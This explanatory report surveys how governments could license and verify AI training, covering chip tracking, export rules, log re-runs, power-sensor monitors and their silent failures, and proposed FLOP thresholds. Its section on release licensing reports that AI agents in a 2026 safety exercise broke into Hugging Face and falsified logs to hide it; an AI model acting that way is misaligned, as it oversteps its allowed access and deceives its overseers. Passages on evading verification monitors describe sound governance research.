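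In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional chip-monitoring software that estimates a chip's location from the signal delay to Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to guessing a computer's location from its internet address, which usually gives the right country but sometimes the wrong city.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software will help Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5% of the world's stock, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia has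 also not said when the requirement will start. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100.

A chip's location does not show who is using it. For a long time, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia, so they could use them without smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out such rentals. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

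Under the rule, a supplier needs a US licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

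This is far below the level at which proposals would license training. At the speeds used earlier, 750 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and they draw less than 1 MW, too little for a satellite search to detect. The rule can cover such small amounts because it relies on contracts and customer records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together toward the limit, and that a data center needs new permission if it starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive. If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

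The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing those figures with the exporters' records would have exposed a discrepancy like Megaspeed's sooner.

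These are national rules, written to keep computing power from certain countries. They don't limit what a company in California can train. An international licensing body could use the same records, but only if the governments that hold them agreed to share them. In November, the United States and nine partners pledged to work together against the smuggling of AI technology (VOA, 2026). The partners include Singapore and South Korea, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based.

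### Chips made in China

None of these measures counts the AI chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs these chips, and Chinese factories make them without EUV machines, using older equipment that takes more steps and produces more defects. Nvidia's software doesn't run on them, and they don't appear in U.S. export records because they are made in China.

Outsiders could estimate how many AI chips Chinese factories make from the machines the factories have bought, but the estimate would depend on the share of chips that work. Suppose a factory can process 2,000 wafers a month for AI chips, with room for 60 chips on each. It would make 1.44 million working chips a year if none failed, 864,000 if 60% worked, and 432,000 if 30% worked. UNODC faces similar uncertainty about coca yields in Colombia.

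The Match Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It might slow production, but if Chinese factories learned to use Chinese machines, outside analysts would lose the equipment records their estimates depend on. Export controls in general give China a reason to build a supply chain that other countries cannot track.

A complete registry would therefore require China to let inspectors into its chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that nobody can track, but they do not say who would do this in China against the government's wishes. China would have little reason to admit inspectors while the United States could use the same records to deny it foreign chips. It might have more reason if the registry covered TSMC's output and American data centers on equal terms.

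## Measuring training inside declared data centers

Even if the United States and China agreed on a complete registry, and a licensing body knew where every declared chip was, its inspectors would learn almost nothing about what the chips were computing by visiting the data centers and counting them. Determining what the chips are computing is called workload verification.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did the operator do the computation it declared? Did that computation follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the operator have undeclared chips? A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. If checks at declared sites catch 95% of unlicensed runs, but searches find only 20% of hidden data centers, a developer who can build a hidden one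 faces a detection probability (p) of about 20%. The methods below work only at declared sites, so they cannot raise that probability.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the options and interviewed 18 experts. These are the main checks that need the operator's cooperation:

| Check | What it measures | What the operator must reveal | Main obstacle in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Whether declared steps give the declared result | Model, data and code for those steps, inside a guarded room | False logs that pass the test |
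| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | That data in readable form | Nobody could reliably match the data to the declared work |
| Power sensors | Electricity use over time | When and how hard the chips work | Converting power into an amount of computation |
| Records signed by the chips | The code and data each chip used | Potentially everything, to software on the chip | Weak chip security |
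| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts fit the declarations | Access to employees, on agreed topics | Employees may lie |

### Logs and partial re-runs

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. Later designs build on its two main ideas, secure logs and partial re-runs:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters, together with the data and code used since the last one.
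2. The chips record a fingerprint of each snapshot, which is a short number calculated from its contents. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the parameters, but it will no longer match if anybody changes the snapshot.
3. The licensing body picks some snapshots at random and asks for the data and code that produced the next one.
4. It repeats that segment of the training on chips it trusts and compares the result with the operator's next snapshot.

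Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 segments, and 1% of them are false. Re-running 300 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, as with missing chips in a registry. This takes 3% of the original computation, or about 870 H100s for 100 days.

A random sample will probably miss a false entry that occurs only once, so Baker and colleagues recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment. One such test, which Choi and colleagues tried in 2023, uses the fact that models tend to predict text better just after training on it. If a snapshot of the model is no better at predicting the data listed in the log, the log is suspect.

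Re-running the training may not reproduce the original result exactly, even if the developer was honest. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the licensing body has to know how large a difference this can cause. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that handles this problem for inference.

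Reinforcement learning is harder to check. The licensing body can usually make a log difficult to fake by requiring the operator to use the training data in a random order. But in reinforcement learning the model often generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. OpenAI paused this stage of training in August 2026.

A re-run needs the model's parameters, data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose doing it in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The licensing body supplies and secures the machines, so it can trust the result. The operator controls what information leaves the cluster, and might allow out only the word "pass" or "fail".

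### Unexplained chip-hours

A correct log shows that the declared run took place, but the same chips might also have done a second one. The licensing body can look for this by comparing the time the chips were active with the time the declared work should have taken:

explained chip-hours = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

In the earlier example, 29,000 H100s working for 100 days provide about 70 million chip-hours. If the operator declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run accounts for nearly all of them. But if the licensing body thinks a competent operator would achieve 50%, it would expect the run to need only 56 million. At that speed, the other 14 million chip-hours would be enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

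The operator in this example may simply be inefficient. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and about 50% is common in training. They suggest that the licensing body could help honest operators become more efficient. That would reduce false accusations, but it might also mean teaching a rival country's companies to train faster.

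The error also matters more at a large site. Using 8-bit numbers, which double its chips' speed, Abilene could deliver about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 1.4% of that, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within about 1% to rule one out. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers checks on sites that are supposed to run only finished models. One of its suggested targets is to account for more than 95% of the computation. It reports no known prototype that has reached this target. At Abilene, the unexplained 5% would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, more than three times the usual threshold.

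Another of its options is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. That should make it hard to continue a training run on chips meant only for inference, but it would be of little use where training is allowed.

### Taps, signed records and interviews

Network taps would show more than the accounts do, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. But a server's connection can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in 10 seconds, so a tap could store only random samples. The links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data center.

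Signed records could be more precise, because the chip would record its own work and inspectors would not have to infer it from outside. But the chip is hard to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's products. If AI chips had a flaw that software could not fix, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Some chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while proving what software is running. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. But *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current versions are generally impractical for large-scale work with the biggest models and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Confidential computing also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which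 would be a problem for China if the manufacturer is American, or for the United States if it is Chinese.

Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the easiest checks to start quickly. Inspectors could ask employees whether the operator's declarations fit what they know. All relevant employees would visit the inspectors' office periodically, so a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informer. Many people could know of a violation. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. But an operator might involve only a few loyal employees, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

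### Detecting training from the current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the best recent test of a power sensor. A sensor around one of the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip took about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a finished model (inference), training a model or doing other computations. The declared work was idling and inference. Training was prohibited, and in some recordings Kimpson used one of five strategies to hide it.

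Earlier researchers trained software on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recognized AI training with 97% accuracy this way. Their software was less reliable when the training was hidden in a way that was not in the examples, though a second test largely fixed this. Kimpson instead trained software only on examples of the declared work and had it flag everything else, so an inspector would not have to guess how an operator might cheat.

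1. The software divides the recording into windows of five seconds and describes each by 25 numbers, which capture how the current fluctuates.
2. From one set of recordings, it learns what declared work looks like. It can then score any new window by how unusual it is.
3. A second set of recordings fixes the threshold, which is the score that only 5% of those windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

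The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by any of the five strategies. Kimpson also ran it continuously on recordings from one day, in which periods of training alternated with declared inference. It detected all 188 training periods, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began. In the others, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, which is short enough to catch a training run that lasts weeks.

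The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, though the recording is so short that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

Even the idle rate of one alarm per chip every 8.35 hours would be a problem at a large site, where 10,000 idle chips would produce about 1,200 alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a big training run should set off thousands of sensors at once, but an experiment on one chip cannot show how well that would work.

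An alarm means only that the chip was doing something undeclared, not necessarily training a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and in a serious case demand that the operator pause the chips. If an AI company rents the chips, inspectors must also work out whether the company or the chip owner is to blame. Requiring owners to report violations would help, because an owner who stayed silent would look complicit.

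Kimpson's experiment fits a ban on training better than a licence. A licence holder's declared work includes training, so the recordings of declared work would have to include it too. When Kimpson added enough training to the recordings, the software also accepted a new training run of the same kind. At a licensed site, inspectors would therefore need logs and re-runs to tell the licensed run from an unlicensed one. The sensor would be more useful at data centers permitted only to run finished models.

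### Silent failures

The monitor's reliability depends on the quality of the recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the recordings leave something out, the monitor can fail in two very different ways.

When Kimpson excluded idle periods from both sets of recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A monitor like that is useless, but inspectors would notice the problem immediately.

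In the second failure, the monitor missed all 188 periods of training and raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson had left idling out of the first set, from which the software learns what is normal, but included it in the second, which sets the threshold. As a result, the software gave the idle windows very high scores. These scores raised the threshold so far that nearly all the idle windows passed, and so did the training.

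Similarly, if someone makes a smoke alarm less sensitive so that cooking doesn't set it off, it may also stay silent during a fire.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training during the recordings, so inspectors have to witness the recordings and be sure that the chips are doing only declared work. Kimpson also recommends recording on several days. In a rough check, software that had learned from a few minutes of inference on one day flagged 29% of the inference on other days.

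Inspectors can also test the monitor by giving it known training work. The working monitor flagged 100% of it, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But ordinary training is easy to recognize, so a monitor can pass this test and still miss training that looks more like inference. Kimpson therefore advises testing monitors with examples that closely resemble the declared work.

### From one chip to a full data center

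Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about 1/6,000 the size of a trillion-parameter model. A frontier training run also uses thousands of chips, and a commercial data center may serve many models to users whose demand changes by the hour. Inspectors would have to record each kind of declared work. Nobody knows how long that would take or whether the software would still recognize training among so many patterns.

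The margin was already thin with one model. The hidden training that looked most like declared work scored at least 0.658. The threshold was 0.629, but different calibration recordings might have raised it to as much as 0.641. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adapts, as a state presumably would.

Software developed in one laboratory to detect hidden training may not work in another. Gargiulo and Kulp improved theirs by adding examples of hidden training. When Kimpson applied the improved version to the H200 recordings, it detected the hidden training it was tested on, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was processing users' prompts, a normal part of inference.

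Precise monitoring may need one sensor per chip, according to Baker and colleagues. The Abilene campus's 1,019,000 H100-equivalents would be about 400,000 B200 chips, so it alone might need 400,000 sensors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power readings set a much tighter limit on hidden computation if the inspector can also re-run the declared work. Re-running it would require more access to the operator's secrets.

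### Access that reveals too much

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, argues that this need for access could prevent an agreement. It draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state wants enough access to check that a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when permitted and prohibited work happen in the same building.

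Negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced this problem in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying a ban would require visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. If each inspection had a 15% chance of exposing a violation, three would give a 39% chance and seven a 68% chance. If deterrence required at least a 50% chance, three inspections would have been too few, but Moscow would not accept seven. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

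The article applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare all training runs above a certain size and let monitors check them. To verify the declarations, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this they could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better analysis software would make both the checking and the spying more effective, and a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

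The article therefore calls for "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, it is unproven that any system can do this against a hostile state. It adds that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

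### How engineers would keep the secrets

Engineers working on verification are trying to meet a similar demand. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator keeps the evidence but hands over something like the fingerprints described earlier, so it cannot change the evidence later. The other side then picks random samples, which the operator enters into a secure computer that releases only an answer in an agreed format. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another version of the same proposal, accepts that some cheating may go unnoticed if it is too small to matter. It also requires that the system not make the data center less secure.

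Cryptographers offer a more ambitious solution, zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing the model or the data. Ideally, a developer could prove that a run stayed below its licensed number of FLOP and reveal nothing else. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that research groups are working on proofs of the computation used in training. Producing a proof used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the inference it described, but the gap has narrowed in the past two years.

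A power sensor's measurements show roughly what a chip is doing but are too crude to reveal the model's parameters. The workshop's report describes this as an advantage where countries worry about commercial secrets.

These replies are strongest on protecting the model itself. The model in the earlier example, with 10¹² parameters, occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the monitoring system releases one "pass" or "fail" a day, it reveals at most about 3,650 bits in ten years, far too few to copy the model.

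The same answers could still reveal how often a company trains, a concern raised in the *War on the Rocks* article. This may matter less for a licensed run, because the developer has already told the licensing body the run's timing and size. It matters more for military work on the same chips. A government could move that work to a separate site, but it would then have to let inspectors in there too, or the licence would not cover the site.

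Few of these tools are ready. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that operators could probably get around the technical checks until research and infrastructure advanced substantially. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one kind of tamper-proof monitoring hardware, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work the following year. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that investing in verification now can make agreements politically possible later.

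*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many approaches were still not ready for use at scale by May 2026. Proving which finished model is running seemed most practical, partly because companies also want this to protect their systems from tampering. A licence with a compute threshold depends on checking how much computation went into training, and that was still a topic for future research.

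## Licensing something that can be seen

When governments cannot measure an activity, they can sometimes regulate something else they can see. Negotiators have done this for nuclear tests and oil tankers, with very different results.

### Explosions and oil tankers

The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. A bomb that explodes in the air releases radioactive dust, which drifts across borders and has no innocent explanation. An American aircraft collected such dust over the Pacific in September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test. An underground one-kiloton explosion in hard rock shakes the earth about as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake, and the world has more than 10,000 earthquakes of that size every year.

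The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans underground explosions only if radioactive debris leaves the country, which is when neighbours could detect them. Its members stopped testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union then exploded more than 1,000 bombs underground and kept developing new weapons.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. By then seismologists could recognize a large explosion, but estimating its size was harder. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because they had calibrated their estimates in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the shock than the rock at the main Soviet site. A Soviet test within the limit could therefore appear to exceed it. A compute threshold has a similar problem if inspectors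 estimate compute from electricity use, because newer chips perform more FLOP with the same amount of electricity.

The first rules on oil pollution from tankers restricted discharges that almost nobody could see. After unloading, a tanker used to fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable. The water mixed with leftover oil, and the crew pumped it out before taking on the next cargo. A 1954 treaty restricted these discharges near coasts. In 1969 governments agreed to limit the oil discharged on each voyage to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or 10 tonnes for a ship that carries 150,000.

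A tanker crew could pump oily water out at night, far from land, and a pilot who found the slick in the morning could rarely tell which ship had left it. Inspectors at the loading port could have looked for suspiciously clean tanks, but oil-exporting countries had little interest in doing so.

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell examined the results in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). According to oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977, the companies' own tankers discharged about three times the 1969 limit on average. Independent owners, who had about two thirds of the fleet, discharged many times the limit. (It did not become legally binding until 1978, so these figures mostly show how little the agreement had changed behaviour.)

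Agreements in 1973 and 1978 required equipment instead. Depending on their age and size, tankers needed separate tanks for seawater, a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water, or both. Mitchell found that by the end of 1991, 94% of large tankers built up to 1979 had one or the other. Of those built from 1980 to 1982, 98% had the separate tanks, and 98% of later ones had both, as the rules required.

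Owners fitted separate tanks even though the tanks took up space that could have held cargo. An owner who wanted an illegal ship needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. Port inspectors could also see whether the equipment was there, and governments had agreed that they could detain a ship without it.

Mitchell's percentages measure equipment, not oil in the sea. But a tanker with separate tanks has much less oily water to discharge, so a rule about the ship's equipment also limited what its crew discharged out of sight.

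### Five things to license

An AI licence could likewise cover something other than the training run. This table compares five options, assuming that no new monitoring equipment exists.

| What needs a licence | Who could notice a breach | How soon | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Investors, staff, cloud companies | Often before training starts | Extra runs by a licensed developer; secret state projects |
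| The data center | Permit offices, utilities, satellite analysts | A year or more before opening, if it is large | Small sites; forbidden runs in a licensed building |
| The chips | Sellers, customs officers, inspectors | At the sale or the next inspection | Smuggled and untracked chips; forbidden runs on legal chips |
| The training run | Staff, cloud companies, inspectors with deep access | During the run at best | Runs at hidden sites; dangerous models below the threshold |
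| The model's release | Customers and competitors | The same day | Models that the developer keeps or a thief steals |

Release is the easiest stage to observe, but licensing it would cover the least, because developers would not need a licence for models they use only in-house. It might even encourage developers to keep their best models to themselves, much as the test ban left governments free to test underground.

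Some harm also happens before release. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. A release licence would not have applied because the company was only testing the agents.

Even when a developer submits a model for a release check, the tests may not show whether it is safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A regulator could see that a company had released a model without permission, but have little basis for deciding which models to permit.

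Licensing the developer allows a large penalty, because a company that loses its licence loses all its future training runs as well as the illegal one. Swarm had a similar reason to stay in good standing with the FCC after its unauthorized launch. A company with no licence to train would also find it hard to raise billions of dollars openly. But the licence does little to reveal whether a company that holds one is carrying out a second, undeclared run.

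A data center licence works best for large sites, which outsiders can find while they are still under construction. If the owner could lose the whole building over one illegal run, the licence also gives it a reason to check each customer's permission first. There is no such check when the developer owns the building.

The comparison with tankers is weaker here than it seems. Separate tanks reduce the oily water that a crew has to discharge, but licensing a data center doesn't reduce the computation its chips can do. The equipment inside would have to limit that computation.

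### Chips that need a licence to run

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into hardware with chip tracking and legal controls on production and trade. The hardware could limit the number of operations a chip performs, or which other chips it can work with. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working unless its owner obtained a new licence for it.

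Suppose a developer is licensed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 29,000 H100s. The licensing body could issue a code that lets each chip perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, after which the chip stops until the owner enters another code. A smuggler who took 10,000 of these chips to a hidden site could use the operations they had left, but would then need new codes from the licensing body. Tankers similarly have to keep returning to ports where somebody can inspect them.

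This changes step 1 of the argument against licensing, since nobody has to notice a breach that the chip prevents. But around 20 million H100-equivalents already exist without such locks. Somebody who has the chip can try to break the lock, and Chinese factories could make chips without one. A counter also can't distinguish training from inference, so a company that gets codes for serving users could use those operations for an unlicensed training run.

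Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require new hardware, are not ready. They argue that legal rules, chip tracking and hardware limits would each fail without the other two.

### Where proposals put their thresholds

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a commonly cited ceiling for a first limit, but other proposals differ from this by a factor of up to 10,000.

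*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the ban would start at only about three times that amount.

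*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would allow more development. Both would require a licence for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more and ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

Scholefield and colleagues list several more proposed thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³, and would ban training anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper discussed below, suggests requiring licences from 10²⁴.

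The table uses the earlier assumption that H100s run for 100 days at 40% of full speed. Satellite searches can probably recognize a data center only above about 10 MW.

| FLOP | What happens there | H100s | Power | Above 10 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil: regulation starts | 1, for 29 days | 1 kW | No |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: monitoring starts | 3 | 3 kW | No |
| 10²³ | Bilge: joint laboratory only | 29 | 29 kW | No |
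| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban; *Civilian AI*: licence | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ceiling; *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*: licence | 2,900 | 3 MW | No |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge: ban | 7,200 | 7 MW | No |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*: ban | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes |

Only the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP is clearly set high enough for satellites to find a site capable of breaking it, and training slowly at a smaller site would make even that less certain. A 10 MW site with chips as efficient as those at Abilene could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 1,200 days using 8-bit numbers. Few developers would wait more than three years for one model, but a government might.

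Training faster makes a run easier to detect. To finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days, a developer needs 29,000 H100s and 29 MW, enough that a satellite search could again find the site. The visibility of a run at a given FLOP threshold therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer trains.

The limit of 16 H100s avoids part of this problem because it applies to equipment. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but about five years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone who obeys the limit at a single site could hardly break the training ban there. But 16 H100s fit in two servers and draw only about 16 kW. Satellites could not detect someone using 32 instead, so enforcement would depend on chip registries and insiders.

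A low licensing threshold can still help enforce a higher ban. Under *A Narrow Path*, an honest developer would need a licence long before it could attempt a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. By then the licensing body would know its staff, its buildings and roughly how many chips it had. A developer that planned to break the ban later would have to hide from the beginning or explain where its chips had gone.

None of these thresholds can stay fixed while algorithms keep improving. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Others suggest a review every few months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. If training that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP could be done with 3 × 10²⁴, the threshold would drop to match, and the power needed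 to reach it in 100 days would fall from 3 MW to less than 1 MW.

That method also depends on knowing about the more efficient model. If its developer keeps it secret, the threshold will stay too high.

### Certifying countries through trade

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that met the organization's standards and a regulator able to enforce them. These are easier to observe than any training run or building.

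The standards could require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and deploying models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP
- for companies that use more than a certain amount of computation for training
- for data centers with more than, say, 1,000 specialized chips.

Data center operators would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse service to unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. A site with 1,000 H100s draws only 1 MW, which is also below the limit for satellite detection. But the operator's purchases would also appear in the chip makers' sales records.

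Certified countries would refuse to import products made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. A government could stay uncertified, but everyone would know, and its companies would lose customers and suppliers.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from American airports if that country falls short of the international standards. China and the European Union have related rules. In shipping, ports can similarly turn away or detain vessels from countries that fail to meet the standards.

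Trager and colleagues also address governments' reluctance to punish each other. A country that imposes sanctions pays part of the cost, while others benefit for free. They suggest making trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that stopped enforcing them would lose its own access. They cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.

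The deterrence condition shows that the scheme is better at deterring countries from staying out than at deterring certified countries from cheating in secret. Suppose a country gains 10 from having no AI rules and loses 30 if others cut off trade. If it stays out, everyone can see that it has not joined, so p, the chance of discovery, is 100% and it loses 30. A certified country that secretly lets a company break the rules loses 30 only if someone finds out. It would still gain on average if the chance of discovery were below 25%, and the certificate itself does nothing to raise that chance.

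Auditors could check a country's laws, budget and technical staff fairly easily. It would be harder for them to detect that a government wanted its competent regulator to ignore violations, as the Soviet government wanted its whaling inspectors to do.

The import ban also has an identification problem. A customs officer can tell which country a car came from, but not whether its engineers used a model trained in an uncertified country. The officer would have to rely on the manufacturer's papers, just as officers rely on a farm's papers when it exports a wild python as captive-bred. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export controls would need further development.

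They identify three other weaknesses. If a large market left, others might stop enforcing the trade restrictions, and the arrangement could collapse. The major powers broadly agree on keeping planes safe and nuclear weapons scarce, but their interests in AI diverge. Rivals might also use the organization to learn about each other's technology.

To limit such leaks, national regulators would deal with the leading companies in their own countries, and international staff would mostly deal with the regulators. Smaller countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. The drawback is that the most advanced companies, which frontier licences are meant to cover, would get the least international scrutiny.

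The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect agreement on those to take longer. A government could therefore avoid the licence by moving a training run into its defence ministry.

### Notification in the European Union

EU law sets a compute threshold, but it doesn't require a licence for training or include such a trade rule. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

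The European Commission, which enforces these rules, learns of such models mainly from their developers. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan a training run's computation in advance, they can often send the notice before training ends. They can also argue that a model above the threshold is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk.

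If a developer does not report a model, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that seems to qualify. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

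Somebody still has to suspect that the model exists and that it is large enough. Meta published the number of parameters (N = 405 billion) and training tokens (D ≈ 15.6 trillion) for the largest version of Llama 3.1. On the day of its release, anyone could have used the formula C ≈ 6ND to calculate that training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. Outsiders would have much less evidence if a company published neither number.

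A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million. If the developer would gain €100 million by staying silent, the deterrence condition requires a chance of detection above 100/700, or about 14%. The earlier example, which used the RAISE Act's first-offence fine, required 99%. The 14% figure assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine and takes away the whole gain, and it may not do either.

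The duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market. A model that an American developer uses only internally can therefore fall outside them, however large it is. The threshold is based on training, but the EU's power over a foreign developer comes mostly from the developer's wish to sell in Europe.

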